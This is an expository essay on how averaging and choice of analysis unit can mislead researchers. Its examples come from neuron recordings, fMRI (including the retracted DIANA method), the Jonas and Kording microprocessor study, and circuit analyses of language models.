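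## Decisions and memories: what averaging over time hides

An electrode records individual spikes, but a neuron's firing is irregular, so researchers usually repeat a trial many times and average the results. If the same change in firing comes at a different moment on each trial, averaging blurs it, as a slow instrument would. Averaging can therefore hide a mechanism that the recording captured.

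### Ramps and steps in the parietal cortex

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), towards the back of a monkey's brain, contains neurons that fire before eye movements to particular places. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, works out which way most of them are going, and answers by looking at one of two targets. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* reports that a neuron's average firing ramps up before an eye movement into the region it responds to, and ramps down before a movement away from that region. The ramp is steeper when more of the dots move together, and average firing reaches about the same level just before every movement into the region.

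The drift-diffusion model explains these ramps as the gradual accumulation of evidence. A quantity x starts at zero and changes in each short interval Δt by

Δx = μΔt + σ√Δt · ε,

where μ is the strength of the motion, σ is the size of the noise and ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The monkey decides when x reaches an upper or a lower bound. If a neuron's firing rate follows x, it wanders on each trial, but the average ramps at a rate set by μ.

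In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (2015), Kenneth Latimer, Jonathan Pillow and colleagues proposed another explanation, that the firing rate jumps suddenly, at a different time on each trial. If a neuron fires 10 spikes per second until it jumps to 50, and the jump comes at 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 milliseconds on five trials, the average over those trials rises from 10 to 50 in steps of 8. With more trials the average becomes a smooth ramp, although the neuron never fires at an intermediate rate. The average is 10 + 40F(t), where F(t) is the share of trials on which the neuron has jumped by time t. If stronger motion makes the jumps come earlier, the ramp also gets steeper.

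Looking at single trials doesn't settle the question. A ramping neuron that is halfway up its ramp, at 30 spikes per second, fires an average of 3 spikes in 100 milliseconds. But counts of 1 and 5 are both common, and these are also the typical counts for the stepping neuron's two levels. Latimer's team therefore built a statistical model of each process and fitted both to each neuron's spikes. The stepping model was the better fit for about three-quarters of the neurons.

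Michael Shadlen and colleagues objected in 2016 that the comparison depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that accumulation explained the existing data better. This timing is hard to know. In the early LIP experiments the experimenter decided how long the dots stayed on, and *Neural correlates and neural computations* says the monkeys probably often finished deciding well before the dots disappeared. A real ramp may fit badly if the model starts or stops it at the wrong time. In 2019 David Zoltowski, Latimer, Pillow and colleagues tried a more flexible ramping model, in which the firing rate had a baseline and did not have to rise in proportion to x. It accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model did. For many neurons the fitted ramps were also so noisy that they were hard to tell from steps, so the original choice between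 two categories was probably too sharp.

Two processes with the same average can differ in how much they vary across trials. For the stepping neuron above, the variance of the firing rate across trials is 40²F(1 − F), which rises to 400 when half the trials have jumped and then returns to zero. Under drift-diffusion, the variance is σ²t, which keeps growing until trials start to reach a bound. But with a single neuron, a researcher first has to separate this variance from the irregularity of the spikes.

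Recording many neurons at once reduces that irregularity without averaging over trials. This was difficult in LIP because neurons that respond to the same region of space are not grouped together in the tissue, so researchers could rarely record many of them simultaneously (*Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*). Steinemann, Stine and colleagues used Neuropixels probes, thin silicon shafts with hundreds of recording sites (*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, 2024). They found that a weighted sum of the neurons' activity behaved like the wandering x of the drift-diffusion model on individual trials. *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, a commentary by Talluri and Nienborg (2024), treats the result as further evidence for that model.

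Summing over neurons can also hide jumps. If 100 neurons each jump once, at 100 different times in a trial, their sum ramps. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* notes that a population can ramp while its individual neurons jump, and tests whether a simulated circuit with 400 output neurons can reproduce both kinds of activity. The population recordings are therefore good evidence that LIP as a whole doesn't jump at a single moment, but weaker evidence that each neuron ramps.

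More recent experiments go beyond choosing between ramps and steps. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* reports recordings of 3,566 LIP neurons over 31 sessions. The monkeys first looked at a neutral target to show that they had decided, then at a target that showed what they had decided. A ramp before an ordinary eye movement could reflect either of these, and the task separates them. In the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) inferred the form of the process from the spikes instead of picking from two candidates. The result was an attractor process, in which activity is drawn towards one of two stable states. Depending on the noise and the strength of the pull, such a process can resemble either a ramp or a step.

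### Sustained firing and bursts in working memory

A similar dispute concerns working memory, the ability to hold something in mind for a few seconds. Since the 1970s, researchers have found neurons in the prefrontal cortex that, on average, keep firing throughout the delay between a stimulus and the response. The usual explanation is that this sustained firing holds the memory.

In 2016, Mikael Lundqvist, Earl Miller and colleagues challenged the view that neurons hold a memory through sustained firing. For *Gamma and Beta Bursts Underlie Working Memory*, they recorded spikes and local field potentials from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. The field potentials contained brief bursts of fast oscillation (45 to 100 cycles per second) whose timing varied from trial to trial. The bursts occurred at a minority of recording sites, where the spikes also carried information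 about the remembered items. The team concluded that sustained firing is largely a product of averaging. If that is right, something other than spikes must preserve the memory between bursts, such as a temporary change in the connections between neurons.

Suppose a neuron fires 50 spikes per second during bursts, which take up a fifth of the delay, and 5 per second the rest of the time. If the bursts come at random, the average is a steady 14. A neuron that fires at a constant 14 has the same average, but its spike counts vary less. In a 100-millisecond window, both neurons fire 1.4 spikes on average. If the steady neuron's spikes occur independently of one another, its counts follow a Poisson distribution, so the ratio of their variance to their mean, called the Fano factor, is 1. For the bursting neuron, if each window falls entirely inside or outside a burst, the ratio is about 3.3.

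Christos Constantinidis and colleagues defended sustained firing in a published exchange with Lundqvist's group in 2018. They argued, among other things, that irregular spikes can make steady firing look like bursts on a single trial, that a population can sustain activity even if each neuron falls silent now and then, and that firing during the delay predicts what the animal will remember. In 2021, Daming Li, Constantinidis and John Murray used models to show that if bursts carry the memory, the Fano factor should rise during the delay. In recordings from three memory tasks, it rose in only a small fraction of neurons, and firing generally became less variable.

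This is strong evidence against bursting as a description of most prefrontal neurons. It's weaker evidence against Lundqvist's proposal, which is about a minority of sites and relies partly on field potentials, which the test didn't use. The question is still open for the neurons most relevant to that proposal.

### One neuron, two sounds

An average over trials can also look like a blend of two responses when the neuron gives one or the other. Caruso, Mohl and colleagues (2018), in *Single neurons may encode simultaneous stimuli by switching between activity patterns*, studied the inferior colliculus, an early stage of the auditory pathway. Its neurons respond to sounds from a wide range of directions, and their firing rate indicates the direction. If two sounds together made such a neuron fire at the average of its responses to each sound alone, the monkey should hear one sound halfway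 between them. But the two trained monkeys correctly looked at both sources in turn on 72 to 77% of trials, depending on how different the pitches were.

Caruso and colleagues recorded 166 neurons while the monkeys heard sound A, sound B or both. The usual analysis, which pools spikes over several hundred milliseconds and over trials, made the response to both sounds look like an average in 81% of cases. The team then compared four models of the spike counts on individual two-sound trials.

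| Model | Spike count on a two-sound trial | Cases (of 72) with probability above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Drawn from the counts for A on some trials and for B on others | 50 |
| Intermediate | Drawn around one rate between those for A and B | 18 |
| Outside | Drawn around one rate above or below both | 4 |
| Single | Drawn around the rate for A alone, or for B alone | 0 |

Each distribution of counts was Poisson. In the mixture model the probability of a count n is

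P(n) = α·Poisson(n; λA) + (1 − α)·Poisson(n; λB),

where λA and λB are the average counts for each sound alone and α is the share of trials on which the neuron responds as if to A. Suppose that λA is 20 and λB is 8, and that four two-sound trials give counts of 19, 7, 21 and 9. Their mean is 14, exactly halfway. A steady rate of 14 could produce them, but an even mixture of 20 and 8 makes these four counts about 13 times more probable. The real test also allowed for uncertainty about the rates and gave the four models equal probability at the start.

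The 72 cases are a small part of the data. The neurons provided 1,484 combinations of two sounds with enough correct trials, but only 363 of these, from 108 neurons, had the Poisson-like counts and clearly different responses to the two sounds that the test requires. The Single model is also so narrow that it could not reach a probability of 0.95, so the lack of Single cases is weak evidence about how often one sound alone determines the response.

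The Intermediate cases could include neurons that alternate within a trial. To check, Caruso and colleagues let α vary within each trial and estimated its course from the spikes. In 28% of the confidently Intermediate cases, the firing moved back and forth between the levels for A and B, while 22% looked like a steady blend. But the analysis focused on whole trials and 50-millisecond bins, and they accept that it would probably have classified faster alternation as a steady blend.

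The alternation doesn't seem to be just noise. Neurons recorded in pairs tended to encode the same sound at the same time, and the local field potential before the sounds began differed between trials on which a neuron went on to respond to A and trials on which it responded to B. In the one monkey that varied the order of its eye movements, firing predicted which sound it would look at first. The team found much the same pattern when it analysed 105 neurons from MF, one of the middle face patches, recorded while monkeys viewed two visual stimuli at once. This suggests that alternation isn't peculiar to hearing, though neither experiment checked whether the monkeys were simply shifting their attention between the stimuli.

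### The order of fast events in a slow signal

Barron and colleagues point out that fMRI's blurred images can still preserve the order of fast events. Wittkuhn and Schuck (2021) tested this in *Dynamics of fMRI patterns reflect sub-second activation sequences and reveal replay*, using sequences whose order they knew.

Thirty-six volunteers saw pictures of a cat, a chair, a face, a house and a shoe. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise each picture from activity in the visual cortex, using slow trials in which the pictures appeared about 2.5 seconds apart. The classifiers were right 69% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On fast trials, all five pictures appeared in a random order for 100 milliseconds each, with gaps of 32 to 2,048 milliseconds. At the highest speed, the whole sequence lasted about half of the 1.25 seconds between one scanner image and the next.

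The order is recoverable because each response first rises and then falls. A simplified version of the model that Wittkuhn and Schuck fitted to the slow trials is

f(t) = (A/2)(1 − cos(2πt/λ)),

where A is the peak of the classifier's response to a picture and λ is its duration, about 6.5 seconds. If a second picture follows after a delay δ, the difference between the two responses, while both last, is

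f(t) − f(t − δ) = A sin(πδ/λ) · sin(2π(t − δ/2)/λ).

The earlier picture's signal is therefore stronger at first, and the later picture's is stronger afterwards. At the highest speed, the first and last pictures start 528 milliseconds apart, so the difference between their signals reaches about 25% of A. For neighbouring pictures, which start 132 milliseconds apart, it reaches only about 6%.

The data showed the predicted reversal. The late phase, in which the most recent pictures dominate, was detectable at every speed, but the early phase was detectable only with gaps of 128 milliseconds or more. When the researchers excluded the last picture from the analysis, they could detect order only with gaps of 512 milliseconds or more. At the highest speeds, the method therefore mostly shows which picture came last rather than the complete sequence.

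Another test was whether the classifiers could detect which pictures had appeared at all. When a picture was shown once and immediately followed by eight repeats of another, the classifiers still gave it a probability of 13.5%, compared with about 8% for pictures that were not shown.

Wittkuhn and Schuck also report that the visual cortex replayed the pictures rapidly while the volunteers rested after the task. No one knows the true order of events at rest, so this finding depends much more on the model. In the hippocampus, where replay is best known from studies of rodents, the classifiers could not reliably recognise even the slow pictures. Ekman, Kok and de Lange (2017), in *Time-compressed preplay of anticipated events in human primary visual cortex*, earlier found a related effect with very fast scanning. After people had learned a sequence of flashes at different places, the first flash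 alone set off activity that resembled the whole sequence but ran faster.

### A direct signal that was not neural

In 2022 Jang-Yeon Park's group at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea reported in *Science* that it had avoided the slow blood response. The method, direct imaging of neuronal activity (DIANA), produced an image every 5 milliseconds. After an electric pulse to the whisker pad of an anaesthetised mouse, the signal rose by about 0.15%, in the thalamus after 12 milliseconds and in the cortex after 25. These times matched electrode recordings.

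A scanner builds an image from many lines of data. DIANA recorded one line repeatedly for 200 milliseconds after a pulse, then gave another pulse and recorded the next line. With 54 lines, each 5-millisecond image combined measurements spread over 10.8 seconds. The method therefore relies on the brain and the scanner behaving identically after every pulse. Wilson, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of 2-dimensional line-scan MRI for directly measuring neural activity*, scanned people in a similar way while they looked at a blank screen. The images contained fluctuations that would be easy to mistake for neural responses, and these fluctuations also appeared in the empty space around the head.

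Other groups could not reproduce the result. In *No Replication of Direct Neuronal Activity-related (DIANA) fMRI in Anesthetized Mice*, Choi, Im and colleagues (2023) repeated the whisker experiment in six mice with a much stronger magnet. After 50 trials, one mouse showed a statistically significant peak of 0.2% (p < 0.0001), but the peak vanished after 100 trials. The average over all 1,050 trials was flat, with noise of about 0.014%, so a peak of 0.15% would have stood out.

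Choi and colleagues could produce a DIANA-like peak by discarding the trials that looked least like one. If the noise at the expected moment is normally distributed and a researcher drops the lowest 20% of trials, the mean of the rest is 0.35 standard deviations too high. In one of the mice, a single trial had noise of about 0.36%, so the false peak would be about 0.13%. Collecting more trials wouldn't shrink it. Park denied having picked trials this way, but *Two studies fail to replicate 'holy grail' DIANA fMRI method* (The Transmitter, 2024) reports Park's account that the original experiment collected 48 to 98 trials per mouse and averaged 40 of them.

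*A different interpretation of the DIANA fMRI signal* (2024), by Valerie Phi Van, Alan Jasanoff and a colleague, did reproduce a peak in rats 18 milliseconds after a shock to the leg. The peak remained when the researchers switched off the cable that delivered the shock and, according to Medical Xpress (2024), when they replaced the animal with a tube of water. The electrical pulse that synchronised the scanner with the stimulator caused the peak by delaying data collection by 10 microseconds each time. The signal disappeared once Phi Van changed how the scanner's program triggered the stimulator, according to the McGovern Institute's *Reevaluating an approach to functional brain imaging* (2024).

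Attempts with other stimuli and species also failed. Cloos, Selingue and colleagues (2024), in *No observation of DIANA signals in rats at 7.0 and 17.2 Tesla*, used flashes of light because the original paper had reported a 0.5% signal for them. They found no signal, although they could have detected a change of 0.1%. Hodono, Rideaux and colleagues (2023), in *Initial experiences with Direct Imaging of Neuronal Activity (DIANA) in humans*, saw a promising rise of 0.05% in one volunteer. But when they made the stimulus four times longer, the rise became shorter, whereas a neural response should have become longer.

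Park's group retracted the paper in 2025. Its later analysis, *Update on the reproduction and interpretation of DIANA fMRI*, found that small oscillations in the scanner's signal can add up to peaks at particular places and times that closely resemble DIANA. According to The Transmitter's *Authors retract Science paper on controversial fMRI method*, the group still considers the sequence from thalamus to cortex hard to explain as coincidence. But the new data show changes at various times across the whole brain, which a small shock should not cause.

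DIANA took images 250 times more often than Wittkuhn and Schuck did, so sampling speed doesn't explain why their method worked and DIANA didn't. Wittkuhn and Schuck used a signal that researchers already understood and measured its shape on separate slow trials. From that shape they predicted the reversal, which they could check against sequences they had set themselves. The DIANA group had no established account of how spikes would change the scanner's signal. Its main evidence was a small peak at the expected time, which an artefact locked to the stimulus can also produce.

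An average can thus suggest a mechanism that occurs on no single trial, whether researchers average a neuron's spikes over trials or a language model's activations over a conversational turn. Researchers needed finer recordings to discover this, but a single neuron's spikes are too irregular for them to tell by eye whether it ramps, steps, bursts or alternates. They made progress when they also specified what each alternative predicts for individual trials. The question remains partly open where the alternatives predict nearly the same spikes, as noisy ramps and steps do.

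## A microprocessor recorded completely: when full detail is not enough

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether a complete, noiseless recording is enough to explain how a system works. Electrode recordings of the brain are noisy and cover a tiny share of its cells, but on a computer chip Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment. They analysed the data with standard neuroscience methods, as if they did not know how the chip worked. The methods revealed many patterns but did not produce anything close to the explanation that engineering students learn.

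### The chip and its known design

The MOS 6502 and a close variant, the 6507, powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. The Visual6502 project removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator built from this wiring diagram runs the Atari's games. Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and simulated 10 seconds of each.

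The chip repeats a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers (stores that hold one byte each). The adders that do the addition consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Because this organization is known, Jonas and Kording could check whether an analysis led towards registers, adders and the cycle, whereas nobody knows a brain's organization well enough to make the same check.

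### Breaking one transistor at a time

To imitate brain lesions, Jonas and Kording forced the chip's transistors to stay on, one at a time, and checked whether it could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Forcing a transistor on made no difference for 1,565 of them, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two games for 200, and stopped only one for 186. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors.) A neuroscientist might conclude that each of the 186 is specialised for one game, and that some are specialised for Donkey Kong.

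No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. Suppose a fault stops an adder from carrying a 1 out of the lowest four binary digits. A game that adds 5 and 6 while starting up still gets 11, but a game that adds 9 and 8 gets 1 instead of 17, and may crash. The broken part would look specialised for the second game, although it does the same job in both.

He and colleagues warn that showing that one region affects one function is not always conclusive. Neuroscientists often look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A but not task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. The chip meets this stricter standard, since disabling some transistors stops only Donkey Kong and disabling others stops only Space Invaders. But it would still be wrong to conclude that those transistors are specialized for one game.

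### Tuning curves and local averages

Jonas and Kording next counted a "spike" whenever a transistor switched from off to on, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, much as neurons in the visual cortex are tuned to orientation. None of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting the brightness. Their activity probably differed between stages of the game that also differed in brightness.

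*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* also averaged transistor switching over regions of the chip, weighting nearby transistors more heavily, to imitate local field potentials. The averages resembled brain recordings. Slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones, in roughly the proportions found in brains, and each region had its own rhythms. Neuroscientists have proposed that such rhythms help brain regions communicate, but on the chip they are by-products of the computation.

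One analysis of these averages, Granger causality, did better. It tests whether the past of one signal improves the prediction of another beyond what the second signal's own past allows. The analysis correctly indicated that the decoders affect the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds results. But it also indicated a link between two parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong, although decoding is independent, and it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall.

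So a coarse method came closer to the chip's block diagram than the tuning curves of single transistors did. This was partly because each average came from a known functional part of the chip. A researcher who did not know the design would have had to find the boundaries of those parts first.

### Reducing 3,510 signals to six

The last analysis used all the transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of activity X as a product WH, choosing W and H without negative entries to minimise the squared error ‖X − WH‖². H contains a few time courses, and W gives the weight of each in every transistor's activity. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity over 100,000 time steps to six time courses and compared these with 25 signals of known purpose.

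One time course closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real parts of the design, but someone who found them would learn only that the chip keeps time and uses memory, not how it adds or decodes an instruction. The match also looks somewhat better than it should, because Jonas and Kording chose the number of time courses, six, by hand to get the most interpretable results.

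### Whether resolution was the obstacle

Finer recording could not have improved these results, because the data had no noise or missing units and the complete wiring diagram was available. Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods may fall short "regardless of the amount of data". They think it would have helped to have experiments that isolate one computation, analyses that search for hierarchical structure, and better theories. For example, if they had known that chips contain adders, they could have looked for adders.

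The study shows that complete detail is not enough for these methods. The claim about the amount of data goes further than the experiment, because the recordings were complete in space and time but covered only three games starting up, so much of what the chip can do never occurred. Jonas and Kording acknowledge this. They deliberately did not write simple test programs for the chip, since neuroscientists cannot do the equivalent with a brain. Researchers who study language models do not have this limitation, because they can write whatever inputs they like.

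The lesion experiment also removed single transistors, which are a poor choice of unit because each does little by itself, and it used a very crude measure of the outcome, whether a frame appeared. NOI Group's *Ed Yong in The Atlantic* quotes the neuroscientist Steve Fleming's comparison with a radio that whistles when someone removes a part, although the part's function was not to prevent whistling. Larger units alone would not have been enough, because removing a whole adder would probably stop every game, as removing any one of 1,560 transistors already did. A researcher would have to check the sums the adder produces to learn that it adds.

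### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists were delighted and others told him he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He said that brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and that a chip runs any program on the same hardware, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Because everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the game's program, using lesions to search for Donkey Kong transistors was bound to mislead. A network that had learned to play the game would store what it learned in its own connections, and some of its units might well be specialised.

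*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, develops this objection. Engineers design each level of a computer to work independently of the details of the others, so there is little reason to expect a transistor's activity to correspond to anything on the screen. Brains and trained networks change gradually, through adjustments that depend on how well the whole system performs, which seems to tie their internal parts more closely to the outside world. Neuroscience has accordingly achieved more than the chip study implies. Researchers have found neurons that respond to a particular person, such as Jennifer Aniston, and have erased specific memories in animals. The essay adds that interpretability researchers have found many meaningful units in language models, but concedes that neither field can explain an outcome as completely as one can explain how a key starts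 an engine.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that trained networks are a better test. They resemble brains more than a chip does, and researchers can record them just as completely. But nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a method has succeeded.

One way around this is to train a small network on functions the researchers choose. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on new inputs and used the same kind of final step for both. Yet in the layer before that step, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one only about 5%. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, showed clear clusters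 for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one. Even the units that carried information about the hard property mostly varied with the easy one.

The bias shrank when the network learned the hard property first, so it depends partly on the order of learning. The bias may also explain why the chip's clock was so prominent. Methods designed to account for as much activity as possible tend to pick out signals that affect many units, whether or not those signals explain the computation. Dimensionality reduction can therefore probably fail on other systems as it did on the chip.

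### Variables that no single neuron carries

A complete set of single-neuron tuning curves can also miss information that the neurons carry together. For example, in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues could still decode task variables from a population of prefrontal cortex neurons after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for those variables.

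A small example shows how this is possible. A monkey sees object A or B, and has to either recognise it or recall it. Two neurons fire at these rates, in spikes per second:

| Task and object | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise A | 20 | 20 |
| Recognise B | 10 | 10 |
| Recall A | 10 | 20 |
| Recall B | 20 | 10 |

Each neuron's rate averages 15 in both tasks, so a search for task-selective neurons would miss both neurons. Together they identify the task perfectly, because their rates are equal when the monkey has to recognise the object and different when the monkey has to recall it. A linear classifier trained to separate the two tasks would fail on these neurons, but one trained to recognise each of the four combinations would succeed.

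Neuron 1 has nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that its response to the object depends on the task. It is uncertain how common this is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited amounts in both areas.

### The unit of explanation as a hypothesis

Researchers usually choose a unit of analysis before they start, and tend to assume the mechanism is organised at whatever level gave them a promising result. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the choice of unit should be treated as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the population still carries the computation without that neuron. One who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons or a local circuit can explain the behaviour.

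On the chip, this would mean testing the "Donkey Kong transistor" against the level above. If the transistor belongs to an adder, breaking it should spoil certain sums in every program that needs them, whereas breaking a transistor specific to Donkey Kong should not affect sums in other programs. The test is easy for anyone who already suspects that the chip contains adders, but the proposal does not explain how to arrive at that hypothesis.

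Hu and colleagues also separate causal relevance (whether changing a part affects the behaviour) from causal role (what the part does). Their main example is an experiment on zebra finch song from *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015). A small brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the birds' songs broke down into something like a young bird's babbling. But when they destroyed Nif in five birds, the songs were close to normal once the birds began singing again two days later.

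The birds had not practised the song in between, so they had not relearned it. Recordings from HVC suggested another explanation. Four birds that had lost most of Nif on one side resumed singing after about 1.3 hours. Some of their song was badly degraded, and HVC's activity during singing was very different from before. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity by the third.

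The team simulated HVC as a chain in which each neuron sets off the next. Suppose a neuron needs 10 units of input to fire, and gets 7 from the previous neuron and 4 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 7, and the song stops. If its threshold then gradually falls to 6, the chain works again. The simulation predicted that songs would slow down and break off early before recovering, and the birds' songs did, although other mechanisms could also explain the recovery. On this account, HVC relies on Nif for excitation but not for the content of the song.

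Otchy and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex badly disrupted the skill in five rats. The team then destroyed the area in one of them, and ten days later the rat performed as well as before.

Setting an attention head in a language model to zero is like silencing Nif, because it may remove a steady input that later layers need for unrelated work. Replacing the head's output with its average should do less damage if those layers need only a steady input. But the model's weights stay fixed during the experiment, so waiting a few days will not reveal which kind of contribution the head made. Ablation can also understate a head's role when later components compensate for its loss. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of compensation varies with the input.

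Their example from mice shows why researchers may need to silence two parts at once. In a 2016 experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues, mice had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, the activity of neurons in ALM, a motor area present in both hemispheres, predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced ALM on one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either side can therefore maintain the plan, and the connection between them lets the intact side restore the other. Silencing only one side at a time would have made each look dispensable.

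A search that breaks one unit at a time will miss units that back each other up. There are too many combinations to test them all, so researchers need some idea of which units might do this before they start.

He and colleagues had already proposed studying networks at several levels. Hu and colleagues add a way to challenge a chosen unit, which is to derive a prediction that would fail at the level above or below if the choice were wrong, then intervene to test it. They report no new experiments. They don't require researchers to search every level, but they give no rule for when to stop. There also isn't always one right level. They cite evidence that a language model's algorithm can stay much the same while the components that carry it out change, in which case a list of components that was accurate for one model would be wrong for the next.

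## Six tasks traced through components, neurons and features

Researchers can check their choice of unit in a language model by tracing the same behaviour through units of several sizes and comparing the circuits. One of the first nearly complete circuits consisted only of attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model ranks the right name, Mary, above John 99.3% of the time. The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these detect that John occurs twice, others steer attention away from John, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

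The search for this circuit did not include the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect on performance, but the model could not do the task when all of them except the first were removed, so the heads can't be the whole mechanism. It was also unclear what the 26 heads do for other tasks. In a larger version of GPT-2, Jack Merullo and colleagues later found that a task about the colours of objects shares 78% of its heads with the name task. This overlap may exist because the two tasks need the same step, or because every task needs those heads.

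### Reuse, necessity and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tried to separate these possibilities. They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", Wang's name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt (CopyColors), and the easy and hard sets of school science questions from the ARC benchmark. They ran the tasks on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find circuits and another 200 to test them.

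They divided each model into coarse units and, separately, into fine units. The coarse units, which they call components, are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. The fine units are MLP neurons, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of them. For each example, they scored every unit and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit, S, contains the units that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits.

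Reuse measures how much of an example's circuit Cᵢ the task's circuit covers, on average:

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. Units a, b and c each appear in at least half of the circuits, so S is {a, b, c}. S contains 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the units in the three circuits, and reuse is 67%.

Necessity compares the damage from ablating S with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size, because removing any large set of units hurts a model somewhat:

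necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / normal accuracy.

If a model normally gets 90% right, 72% without the random set and 27% without S, the necessity of S is 45/90, or 0.5.

The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average drop when the other five tasks' circuits are ablated one at a time. If addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is ablated, and 10, 20, 20, 20 and 30 points when each of the others is, the gap is 60 − 20 = 40 points. A gap of zero means that ablating the task's own circuit lowers its accuracy no more than ablating another task's circuit does on average.

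### Scoring units with gradients

Li and Subramani estimated each unit's effect with gradients instead of patching it. They paired each example x with a corrupted version x′ that has a different right answer, such as another sum or the same sentence with the names swapped. Attribution patching scores a unit by

score = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L/∂a,

where a is the unit's activation and L is the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient ∂L/∂a is the slope of L at the normal input, and the estimate fails if the slope changes on the way to x′. Suppose that L rises with a until a reaches 1 and is flat from there on, and that a is 3 on x and 0 on x′. Patching the unit lowers L by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the score is zero too.

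Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several inputs between x′ and x. If a changes evenly, its values at five steps are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The slopes at those values are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, compared with a true effect of −1.

Relevance patching (RelP) takes a single backward pass. It leaves the model's output unchanged but computes the gradient as if the nonlinear parts of the model were constants, fixed at their values on the current input. It also halves the gradient wherever an MLP multiplies two quantities. If these are 2 and 3, each quantity times its gradient is 6, so without the halving the two scores would add up to 12, twice their product. Because RelP treats the attention weights as constants too, a unit's score leaves out any effect it has on where a head attends.

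### Components recur across examples, neurons differ between tasks

Li and Subramani found that the two kinds of circuit have opposite strengths:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

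The same components recur across examples of a task, but also across different tasks. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG selected identical component circuits for evaluating logical expressions and for choosing a name. Neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlap, except for the two sets of science questions, but few neurons recur across examples of the same task. The contrast was similar when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of zero, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

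Much of this follows from the size of the units. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so, like a voxel in a brain scan, it can be active for many unrelated reasons. If each example of a task relies on different neurons in the same block, the block appears in every example even though no single neuron does. The block also appears in every task's circuit if different tasks rely on different neurons in it.

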